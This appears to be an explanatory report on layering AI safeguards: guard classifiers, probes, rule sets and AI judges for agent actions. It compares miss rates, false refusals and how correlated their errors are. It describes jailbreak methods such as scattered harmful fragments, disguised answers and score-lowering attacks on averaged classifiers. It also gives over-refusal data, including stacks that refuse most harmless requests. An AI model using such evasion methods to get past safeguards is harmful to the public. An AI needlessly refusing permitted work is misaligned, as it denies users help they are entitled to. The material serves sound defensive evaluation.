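Adding the other six safeguards to the guard classifier raised false refusals on the matched harmless requests from 26% to 83%. The full set refused 570 more of every 1,000 such requests and stopped perhaps 7 more of every 1,000 attacks. Few developers could justify that trade-off, even if the extra protection were real.

The 60% prediction includes every request that at least one safeguard refused when tested alone. The assembled stack refused all of those and 23 others that no safeguard had refused alone. No attacker was involved and the results were the same in all three runs, so an attacker's luck can't explain the gap. The six-layer stack without the guard classifier refused 82%, compared with a predicted 56%, so the classifier isn't the cause either.

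Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to the two safeguards that change how the model answers. The refusal-priming prompt makes the model more cautious, and the aggregator gives it requests with scrambled characters. The cautious model may well refuse a scrambled request that it would have answered if the text had been clean or the prompt had been absent. These changes also affect what later safeguards have to judge. The layers therefore made different decisions inside the stack than they did alone, while the usual formula for combined false refusals assumes that their decisions stay the same.

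By contrast, aspirin and the choice of anticoagulant hardly interacted in AUGUSTUS, so doctors could have predicted their combined effect on bleeding quite well from their separate effects.

Some of the safeguards' false refusals overlapped, which should have kept the total down, but the interactions added far more refusals than the overlap removed. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculate that the seven would refuse 81% if their false refusals were independent, but this counts the model's own 8% seven times. Counting it once lowers the figure to about 68%. The separate tests gave 60%, which is lower still because of the overlap.

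The refusal-priming prompt looks like the worst choice against the main attacker. It had no measurable effect on attack success and raised the refusal rate on the larger harmless set from 16% to 86%. Cui and colleagues found that such instructions increase refusals of harmless requests more in some models than in others. When they told GPT-3.5 to be both helpful and safe, it refused about 35% more harmful requests and 55% more harmless ones. For one of Mistral's large models, the increases were about 20% and 10%.

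On Llama-2, the full stack blocked all 300 attacks, but it also refused all 500 harmless but borderline requests. Without any safeguards, Llama-2 already refused half of the matched requests and 88% of the larger set.

### A different attacker and other limits

Against the first kind of attacker Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, the guard classifier seemed to be the only safeguard worth keeping. A second kind was far better at getting past the classifier, although its success rate on the undefended model was much lower because it made about a thirtieth as many attempts per topic.

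| Safeguard | Success rate, main attacker | Success rate, second attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |

The guard classifier seems to have stopped very few of the second attacker's attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of them failed against it, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all. This comparison may slightly understate the classifier's effect, because the attackers could search longer against a safeguard than against the undefended model. The refusal-priming prompt, which was useless against the main attacker, prevented about two thirds of the second attacker's successes.

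The study's best argument for layers is that a company doesn't know which attacker it will face, and a safeguard that adds nothing against one may be the most useful against another. A stack containing both the guard classifier and the refusal-priming prompt might do reasonably well against both attackers, but we don't know, because the results for the second attacker cover only single safeguards. The refusal-priming prompt would also still cause many false refusals.

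A safeguard's value also depends on the model it protects. The perturbation aggregator clearly helped Vicuna. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested Llama-2 with and without the aggregator on the same 100 prompts, which the attacker had prepared against it. Of these, 53 produced harmful answers with the aggregator and 42 without it. The difference could be chance, but the aggregator could plausibly have made Llama-2 less safe, because scrambling a request can disrupt the model's tendency to refuse as well as the attack.

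The automated grading probably made every safeguard look a little better than it was. One of the two researchers checked 618 answers, mostly difficult cases, and judged 494 of them harmful, while the automated grader had counted 402. Using the human judgments raised the attack success rates by at most 6 percentage points, too little to affect the main conclusions about the guard classifier.

The choice of models is a more serious limitation. Vicuna and Llama-2 are tiny and very old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer model might handle a cautious instruction or scrambled text much better. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested each safeguard at only one setting. A stricter middle probe might have caught more attacks, but the probe they tested already refused too many harmless requests. The study is therefore poor evidence of how well commercial stacks work, including those with classifiers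 trained on large amounts of data about particular dangers. Its lessons about method apply more widely, especially the need to test a stack as a whole and compare it with the undefended model.

### Stacks of stronger classifiers

Layers did much better in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), which tested 15 defenses against attacks that did not adapt to them. When guard classifiers checked the model's answers, Llama Guard alone cut attack success by 67%, WildGuard alone by 71%, and the two together by 84%.

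The independence test from the drug trials can also be applied here. Alone, Llama Guard missed 33% of successful attacks and WildGuard missed 29%. If they failed independently, the two together would miss about 10%. If Llama Guard caught nothing that WildGuard missed, they would miss 29%. Together they missed 16%, so adding Llama Guard to WildGuard gave about two thirds of the benefit that independence predicts. The calculation is rough because the percentages are averages over several attacks and two models, but the result is similar to that in CURE, where clopidogrel gave 70 to 80% of its predicted benefit.

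The largest stack that Luo and Han recommend combines five classifiers with an instruction reminding the model to answer responsibly. It cut attack success by 97.4% on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. On a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, it stopped every attack that had succeeded without defenses, but wrongly refused 7.6% of 250 harmless requests. Without defenses, the model refused none of them. A lighter combination of two classifiers cut attack success on the same model by 90.4% and wrongly refused only 1.2%. Most of the larger stack's false refusals therefore came from stopping the last 10% of attacks. Cui and colleagues consider these harmless requests too easy for modern models, so a harder set would probably produce more refusals.

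Two differences could explain why these stacks did much better than the one in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. Luo and Han combined several classifiers that each stopped a large share of attacks, whereas most of the seven safeguards around Vicuna stopped almost none. Luo and Han also selected attacks that worked well on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may have excluded attacks aimed at particular defenses. Their figures are a reasonable guide to ordinary misuse with known techniques, but probably overstate the protection against a determined attacker who studies the stack.

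Even against harder attacks, a second defense sometimes adds protection without adding false refusals. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) reports tests on models that accept images as well as text. In one setup, adding a second defense lowered attack success from 72% to 55% and left false refusals at 64%. In another, attack success fell to 30% while false refusals stayed at 84%. In both setups, however, the first defense was already refusing most harmless requests, and few people would use a product that refused so often.

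## Fixed rules and AI judges checking an agent's actions

An AI agent carries out tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files, sending data over the internet and changing databases. Because some of these actions are impossible to undo, many developers check each action before it runs. One kind of check is a set of fixed rules that compare the text of the action with patterns a programmer wrote in advance. Another is an AI judge, an ordinary chat model instructed to decide whether the action is safe.

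In October 2026, Yang found that safeguards as different as these fail more independently than safeguards of one kind. A rule set and a judge rarely missed the same harmful action, while two judges often did, even when they came from different companies.

### The actions and the safeguards

Yang used 1,119 example actions from three collections, each with a label for the correct decision.

| Collection | Harmful | Harmless | Borderline | Total |
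|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the rules | 129 | 133 | 38 | 300 |
| Written later by the same project | 344 | 188 | 98 | 630 |
| Unfamiliar to the rules | 87 | 58 | 44 | 189 |
| All | 560 | 379 | 180 | 1,119 |

The borderline actions deserve a warning but not a block, and they don't count toward either error rate.

The rules had an advantage on everything except the unfamiliar actions. Yang (2026) explains in *AgentTrust*, a report from May, that when a later example exposed a gap in the rules, the project added a rule and kept the example in the test. A language model helped to write and label the unfamiliar actions. Yang kept only those that an independent person labelled the same way without seeing the original label, so the remaining cases are mostly clear-cut.

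The rule set contains 174 rules and uses no AI. The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Each example came with a written description, which Yang hid from these judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a word that revealed the answer. When Yang showed the descriptions to a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, its misses on the unfamiliar actions fell to zero.

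A safeguard could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it, or send it to a person for review. Yang counted harmful actions sent for review as caught under a lenient definition and as missed under a strict one. The strict definition is the right one if nobody is there to review them. The choice of definition matters most for GPT-5.5, which sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% under the lenient definition and 9.8% under the strict one.

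### A second judge compared with a rule set

Under the lenient definition, Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions (10.5%), and the rule set missed 13.4%. Someone who already used Opus and looked only at these rates would add Haiku rather than the rule set.

| Safeguard added to Opus | Caught, of Opus's 59 misses | Missed by both | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 30 (51%) | 5.2% | 1.1% |
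| Rule set | 52 (88%) | 1.3% | 1.4% |

Haiku caught almost 90% of all harmful actions but only about half of those that Opus missed. The correlation between their misses was about 0.43. The rule set caught about the same share of Opus's misses as of all harmful actions, as expected if the rule set's misses were independent of Opus's. By the measure used for the drug trials, Haiku gave a little under 60% of the benefit expected from an independent layer, and the rule set gave all of it. Clopidogrel gave 70 to 80% in CURE.

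The other pairs showed the same pattern. Correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.60 between two judges and from −0.04 to 0.04 between the rule set and a judge.

### Counting equivalent independent layers

To compare stacks, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the single miss rates)

For two layers, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The count n is the number of independent layers, each with that average miss rate, that would let through the same share of harmful actions. Two layers that fail independently have a count of 2. For Haiku and Opus, it is

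ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.3

so the two judges together protect about as well as 1.3 independent ones.

The count is at its floor when the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one misses. Replacing the joint miss rate with the lowest single miss rate gives this floor, which is 1 if the layers have equal miss rates but can be much higher if they don't. Suppose one layer misses 10% of harmful actions and another misses 50%, including all of that 10%. The weaker layer then adds no protection, but the count is still ln(0.10) / ln(0.22), or about 1.5. A count of 1.5 therefore means little without the floor.

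| Stack | Lenient count (floor) | Strict count (floor) |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 (1.00 to 1.41) | 1.22 to 1.44 (1.02 to 1.17) |
| Rule set and one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 (1.06 to 1.36) | 1.86 to 2.09 (1.01 to 1.09) |
| All four judges | 1.79 (1.61) | 1.65 (1.13) |

Counts slightly above 2 mean the two layers overlapped a little less than expected by chance, but the differences are too small to matter.

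The count adjusts for the layers' accuracy, so it measures independence rather than total protection. In raw numbers, under the strict definition, all four judges missed the same 19 harmful actions, while the rule set and a single judge both missed between 7 and 14, depending on the judge. The rule set with any one judge therefore did better than the four judges together. It would also be much faster, since Yang's May report gives about 2 milliseconds per action for the rules and more than a second for a judge. Under the lenient definition, the four judges look better, with 5 joint misses against 2 to 10 for the rule set and one judge, but this depends on people handling GPT-5.5's reviews correctly.

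Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Under the strict definition, pairs of Claude models had counts of 1.22 to 1.32, and pairs that combined DeepSeek's model with another judge had counts of 1.26 to 1.34.

### What a safeguard adds to a stack

Developers usually report how well a safeguard works by itself. Yang checked whether that figure predicts how much the safeguard adds to others. The four judges form four groups of three. For each group, Yang found the harmful actions that all three judges missed and counted how many of them another safeguard caught. The table uses the strict definition.

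| Added safeguard | Miss rate alone | Caught, of the 19 to 32 actions that three judges missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule set | 13.9% | 17 to 28 |
| Rule set with extra rules | 11.1% | 17 to 28 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 0 to 13 |
| Simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 or 3 |

The rule set and the average fourth judge were almost equally accurate alone. Added up over the four groups, though, the rule set caught 86 of the remaining actions and the fourth judge 22. (Under the lenient definition, the gap was much smaller, at 31 against 21.)

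The extra rules are the clearest example. With them, the rule set alone missed 20% fewer harmful actions, but they added nothing to any of the four stacks because the judges were already catching every action that the extra rules caught. The list of 50 patterns misses most harmful actions, but it caught a few that three judges had missed. Like the extra rules, aspirin seems to be redundant after the first few months with ticagrelor.

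This example shows that a safeguard's own miss rate can be a poor guide to its value when combined with other safeguards. It covers only one set of extra rules, which caught fewer than 20 new actions, so it does not show that improving a rule set is generally pointless.

### False alarms on harmless actions

Yang also counted how many of the 379 harmless actions the Claude judges flagged. The table compares the main test with a repeat that used fixed model versions.

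| Judge | Main test, harmful missed | Main test, harmless flagged | Repeat, harmful missed | Repeat, harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 10.5% | 4.2% | 12.9% | 4.7% |
| Sonnet | 17.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 20.1% |
| Haiku | 10.5% | 4.7% | 8.8% | 3.4% |

The newer version of Sonnet used in the main test missed many harmful actions but rarely raised a false alarm, while the older version used in the repeat missed few but often raised false alarms. The change of version can't fully explain this difference, because an earlier run flagged only 1.6% of harmless actions, and Yang's records list the same older version for that run. Small differences in how a developer runs a judge can apparently change its error rates a lot.

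A developer may not know which version of a model is running. In the main test, an older version of Opus answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions that Yang had sent to the newest version. The overlap between safeguards was still nearly the same in the repeat. Under the strict definition, the counts were 1.20 to 1.37 for two judges and 1.88 to 2.18 for the rule set with one judge.

The rule set flagged 17 (6.9%) of the 246 harmless actions outside the collection used to develop it. Each of the four main judges flagged at most one of those 17, although DeepSeek's judge flagged six. So when a developer adds one of the main judges to the rules, nearly all of the judge's false alarms are on actions that the rules did not flag. The false refusals of the seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested overlapped much more. A designer wants two safeguards to share few misses and many false alarms,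 and a rule set and a judge seem to meet only the first of these aims.

In Yang's May report, a DeepSeek judge checked every action that the rules had not blocked, and the stricter decision applied. Adding the judge reduced misses from 6.4% to 0.3% on the collection of 630 actions, but raised false alarms from 2.1% to 4.8%. On the 300 actions used to develop the rules, misses fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, while false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0%.

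These rates are less favorable than they look if harmful actions are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million actions are harmful. At the rates for the larger collection, adding the judge would catch 61 more harmful actions and flag about 27,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 440 for each additional harmful action caught. Some of those flags would only be warnings. The extra flags may be worthwhile for an agent that could delete a company's records, but a programmer who has to respond to every flag would probably switch the judge off.

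A developer can reduce this problem by limiting when the judge may overrule the rules. In a follow-up from June, also titled *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), the judge could make a decision stricter only when it was confident. Misses on the 630 actions fell from 6.1% to 0.9%, and false alarms stayed at 2.1%. This is much better than letting either safeguard block freely. However, the right confidence threshold varied between providers, so a developer would have to find it again for each new judge.

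### Similar mistakes in separately written programs

The 27 separately written programs from the last section overlapped in a similar way. Students at two American universities wrote them for a missile-defense task, as Knight and Leveson explain in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The programs were individually very good. Six never failed in a million tests, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of them.

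If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests, given their individual failure rates. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these shared faults tended to be subtle, such as overlooking one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line.

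Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not apply to other programs, and they did not conclude that engineers should never use several versions. Supporters of the method still criticized the experiment, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tested 48 programs, written in three programming languages by models from several companies. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake, which models from different companies made in all three languages.

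Ron and colleagues then had every possible group of three programs decide by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests, a useful improvement, but it would have been less than one if the programs had failed independently.

In both experiments, the authors worked separately but could solve the problem in whatever way seemed natural, so it isn't surprising that many of them made mistakes in the same places. The rule set and the judges in Yang's study differ more fundamentally, because the rules match patterns while the judges interpret what an action would do. This probably explains why they overlapped so little, though Yang tested only one rule set thoroughly, and other kinds of fixed check might behave differently.

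### Shared errors between language models

The overlap between judges fits other research on language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

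Models from the same company were more alike, and so were models with higher accuracy, even when different companies had built them. If this continues, adding a second judge may help less as judges improve. The 60% figure alone does not give a joint miss rate, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers as judges of whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the nine had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

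Kohli calculates that the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. This figure isn't comparable with Yang's count, because it is based on the average correlation between judges and applies to a majority vote, not to a stack in which any layer can block. But the practical conclusion is similar. Using only one judge from each developer did not help (1.9 votes). A panel of ten people would be equivalent to about four to six independent votes.

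The cause of the overlap is still unclear. Yang estimates that between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses occur because some actions are harder to judge. The estimate depends on how a miss is defined and which other safeguards' errors are used to measure difficulty. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an answer, and found that it explained only about 7% of the gap between the vote's actual and predicted accuracy.

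The two studies explain different quantities, so the percentages don't conflict. One plausible interpretation is that language models struggle with many of the same cases, which are often not the ones people find hard. If so, a human reviewer might add more than another AI judge would, though neither study tested this.

### Small numbers, unfamiliar actions and attackers

The rule set and a judge missed so few of the same actions that the estimates for these pairs are imprecise. Yang compared each of the four rule-and-judge pairs with each of the six pairs of judges. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped in 2 of these 24 comparisons under the strict definition and in 10 under the lenient one. Within any single collection, nearly all of them overlapped. Yang also tested whether the rules and the judges fail independently, using limits set before collecting the final data, but the test did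 not establish independence. The results are still fairly good evidence that a rule set's misses overlap less with a judge's than two judges' misses overlap with each other.

The rules were also much weaker on unfamiliar material, where they missed 52.9% of the harmful actions, compared with about 6% in each of the other collections. The rule-and-judge pairs had high strict counts on these actions (1.75 to 2.05), but their floors were also high (1.54 to 1.73) because the rules were so much less accurate than the judges. Even a fully independent layer with this miss rate would let through about half of what the judge missed, so independence is valuable only if the added layer also catches a reasonable share of the harmful actions.

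All three collections came from the project that built the rules, so a test on another team's material is especially informative. Yang ran the rules and the Claude judges on 558 examples of risky code from another team's collection. Under the strict definition, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. Pairs of judges were still much closer to complete overlap than rule-and-judge pairs were. But the rule-and-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, rather than nearly independent as in the main result. Developers should therefore expect less from a rule set on new kinds of action than the main result implies, at least until somebody has tested the rules and judges together on those actions.

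No attacker adapted to the safeguards in any of these tests, unlike in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. An attacker needs only one harmful action that both safeguards miss, and could then keep using it. A count near 2 is based on how often the safeguards failed together on a fixed set of examples, so it is a better guide to protection against an agent's own mistakes than against an attacker.

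## Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous weapons information

Since 2025, Anthropic has run guard classifiers around its more capable Claude models to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has also paid outsiders to try to get past them, so these safeguards have faced attackers who adapt, unlike the rules and judges in Yang's tests. Anthropic has published two generations of the design. Between the first and the second, its researchers reduced the system to a single classifier, then added layers back in a way that made it need much less computing power. Nearly all the evidence on these classifiers comes from Anthropic.

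### Two classifiers, either of which could block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the first generation of these classifiers. The researchers began with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. The list for chemical weapons, for instance, allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and prohibited help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote harmful and harmless examples to match the list, and the researchers trained the classifiers on them. To cover a new danger, they could change the list and train again.

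One classifier judged the user's request, and the other judged only the answer. The second updated its estimate with each new word or part of a word and could stop the model mid-sentence. Either classifier could block an exchange. Sharma and colleagues justified using both with the Swiss cheese argument.

Anthropic tested two versions of its classifiers. The first, a prototype, refused far more requests than later versions. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, offered them up to $15,000, and estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

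The second version was meant for everyday use, and the researchers tested it with automated attacks. The protected model refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past the model's own training. In a bounty program, however, attackers found one universal jailbreak, a method of attack that works on most of the forbidden questions in a field.

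### One classifier that reads both sides

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks that got past the two classifiers and found two kinds. One scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless text. The other gets the model to disguise its answer so that it can be understood only when read with the question.

If one classifier checks only the question and another checks only the answer, a harmful exchange can get past both when the answer is disguised and the question looks harmless on its own. Each classifier has only half the evidence, so better training for either one might not help much.

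These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues do not find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that impair the model less.

Their remedy was a single exchange classifier, which judges the request first and then keeps judging the answer, together with the request, as the model writes it. Human attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as they did with the older pair of classifiers. Judging the request and answer together seems to have worked better than judging them separately, though the exchange classifier was also a larger model than the old output classifier, which may explain part of the gain. It needed 50% more computation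 than the pair.

### A cheap first stage

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front. It checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The smaller classifier never refuses anything, so its false alarms don't bother users. The researchers set it to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and it passed on about 10% of all traffic.

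The first stage cost about a third as much to run as the second. If running the second stage on everything costs 1, the two-stage system costs

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage makes up 77% of that, so any large further saving had to come from there. The whole system needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier accounts for a factor of 3. Screening and the other changes account for the remaining factor of 1.8.

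### When either may block and when both must agree

The first-generation system refused an exchange if either classifier flagged it. The two-stage system refuses only if the first stage flags an exchange and the second stage then flags it too. Under the first rule, a harmful request gets through only if both classifiers miss it, but a legitimate request is refused if either wrongly flags it. Under the second, a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it, but a legitimate request is refused only if both wrongly flag it. If the stages err independently, with miss rates p₁ and p₂ and false-flag rates f₁ and f₂, the two-stage system misses 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of harmful requests and wrongly refuses f₁f₂ of legitimate ones.

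Suppose each safeguard misses 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. The table gives the results for independent errors and for errors with a correlation of 0.4.

| Rule | Misses, independent | False refusals, independent | Misses, correlation 0.4 | False refusals, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safeguard alone | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Either may block | 1% | 1.99% | 4.6% | 1.59% |
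| Both must agree | 19% | 0.01% | 15.4% | 0.41% |

Suppose two independent safeguards screen a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. Blocking a request when either safeguard flags it would let through 10 harmful requests and wrongly refuse about 20,000 legitimate ones. Requiring both to flag it would let through 190 harmful requests but wrongly refuse only about 100 legitimate ones. Blocking on either flag suits dangers where one miss could be catastrophic, while requiring both suits minor harms.

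The effect of overlap also reverses when both classifiers must agree before blocking. Shared misses then do less damage than separate ones, and only shared false alarms lead to wrongful blocks.

A miss rate of 19% would be far too high for a weapons safeguard. The two-stage system avoids this by using a first stage that flags requests very readily. Suppose the first stage misses only 1% of harmful requests but flags 10% of legitimate ones, while the second still misses 10% and wrongly flags 1%. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 10.9% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 0.1% of legitimate ones. Compared with the second stage alone, the pair's miss rate is about one percentage point higher, but it makes 90% fewer false refusals.

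It is optimistic to assume that the two stages make errors independently, because a harmless question about toxins may well trigger both. But even if the first stage flags everything that the second would wrongly refuse, false refusals stay at 1% and the system still costs less to run. If false refusals do fall, the designer can make the second stage stricter and recover more protection than the first stage lost.

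### A probe averaged with a classifier

In the final system, a probe replaces the small classifier. As Claude processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a harmfulness score. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

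Anthropic's researchers had tried this before. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a probe could perform as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

The researchers made two changes to how they trained the newer probe. One odd word can produce a high score by accident, so they averaged scores over 16 tokens. Their labels also applied to whole exchanges, which could have taught the probe to give a harmless opening a high score because the conversation turned harmful later, so they gave most of the weight in training to the points where the probe's harm scores were highest. Each change reduced successful attacks, and using both reduced them the most.

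They tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers. It did better than the small classifier from the two-stage system and almost as well as the larger one. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions, which is a drawback because scientists are especially likely to trigger this safeguard.

In the production system, the probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

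final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A higher score means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, so a strong signal from one outweighs a weak opposing signal from the other.

Averaging helps most when the two scores contain different information. On the recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger external classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other. This is a little surprising, because all three learned from the same kind of data, and the probe's training labels came from another classifier, whose mistakes it could have learned to copy.

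The difference probably comes from their inputs. An external classifier has to interpret the text by itself, and it is usually smaller than the model it protects. The protected model must interpret a disguised request to answer it, so its activations may reveal a meaning that the external classifier misses. But the probe is only a weighted sum of those activations, and a separate language model can detect patterns that the probe cannot represent. This fits Yang's finding that a rule set and a judge overlap less than two judges do.

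Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its answers. That may be true of this probe, but not of probes in general. The two probes that Alotaibi and Ahmed put around Vicuna blocked almost none of the adapted prompts.

Two safeguards whose scores have a low correlation could still miss the same attacks. They could rank most attacks differently but both give low scores to the same few dangerous ones. The correlation also covers only attack attempts, so it doesn't show whether the probe and the classifier raise false alarms on the same legitimate requests.

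### Comparing safeguards at the same refusal rate

Lowering the score at which a classifier blocks makes it catch more attacks but also refuse more legitimate requests. One classifier can therefore miss fewer attacks than another simply because its threshold is stricter. In their tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted every classifier and combination to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of a million real chatbot conversations. Differences in miss rates then reflect how well each one separates harmful from harmless exchanges.

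Drug trials rarely allow such a clean comparison. TRITON-TIMI 38, for example, could not establish whether prasugrel would still do better than clopidogrel at doses that caused equal bleeding.

To see how much the adjustment matters, suppose each of two safeguards misses 10% of harmful requests when set to refuse 0.1% of legitimate ones. Their scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. The designer then adjusts every combination of the two until it also refuses 0.1% of legitimate requests.

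| Way of combining | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|
| One safeguard alone | 10% |
| Either may block | 2.0% |
| Both must agree | 1.2% |
| Scores averaged | 0.1% |

The first two rules gave very different results when the safeguards kept their original settings. Here they do about equally well, because the designer can let each safeguard flag about 3% of legitimate requests when both must agree, but only 0.05% when either can block. Averaging does best because it uses each safeguard's full score, while the other rules reduce each score to yes or no.

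The advantage of averaging shrinks as the scores become more correlated. In the same example, if the correlation is 0.5 for both harmful and legitimate requests, the average misses 2.5% of the harmful ones. If it is 0.8, the average misses 6.5%. With identical scores, it misses 10%, the same as one safeguard alone. This is why adding a probe to a classifier can help more than adding a second classifier of similar accuracy.

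The results on recorded attacks fit this pattern. Averaging the probe with the larger classifier let through far fewer attacks than either alone, while averaging the two external classifiers helped only modestly. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the test data, which inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well. When they used the probe to decide which exchanges the classifier should check, the pair still outperformed the classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computation.

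Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, and averaging has a weakness that an attacker might exploit. If an attack lowers the external classifier's score to −6, a probe score of 4 is not enough to block it, because the weighted average is −0.5. A system that let either safeguard block could still stop that attack. Recorded attacks are a poor test of this weakness because nobody designed them to beat the combined safeguards.

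Equal refusals on WildChat also don't guarantee equal refusals elsewhere. WildChat is mostly everyday conversations, so the probe's extra false alarms on scientific questions would hardly affect the results.

### Four systems under human attack

Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack four complete systems. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The first system in the table is their rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

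| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier averaged | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

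The final system needs about a fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier needs, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The evidence for better protection is weaker because the counts are small. If the final system were no better than the first, a result at least this favorable would occur about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first. Chance would produce a gap that large in their favor about 5% of the time. The newer systems are therefore probably safer than the first, but the data are insufficient to rank them against each other.

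The tests also differed. The first system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Opus 4, and the last protected Sonnet 4.5. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave attackers the old questions and grading guides to practice on. Better-prepared attackers should have made the later systems look worse, but it may have been harder to get answers to the new questions, so it is unclear whether the changes favor the earlier or the later systems.

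A rate per attempt can also make an attack sound less likely than it is. The one vulnerability in the final system took about 30 hours to find, which is not much for someone planning a weapon. No attack on that system answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. No attack in the bounty program did so against the two-stage system either, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

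Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Compared with the rebuilt version of that system, which refused 0.073%, the drop is about a third. The final system refused about 140 more requests per million than the two-stage classifiers did, though the two ran on different models in different periods. So the last step mainly saved computation and may have slightly increased refusals.

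Refusing even 0.05% of requests can be a serious burden if the refusals fall on a few people. If 1% of requests concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals were among them, the classifiers would refuse 5% of biology and chemistry requests. Some refused requests are presumably harmful, so the rate of false refusals is somewhat lower.

### The classifiers on Anthropic's 2026 models

Anthropic has kept changing the classifiers, so the January figures may not apply to its later models. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

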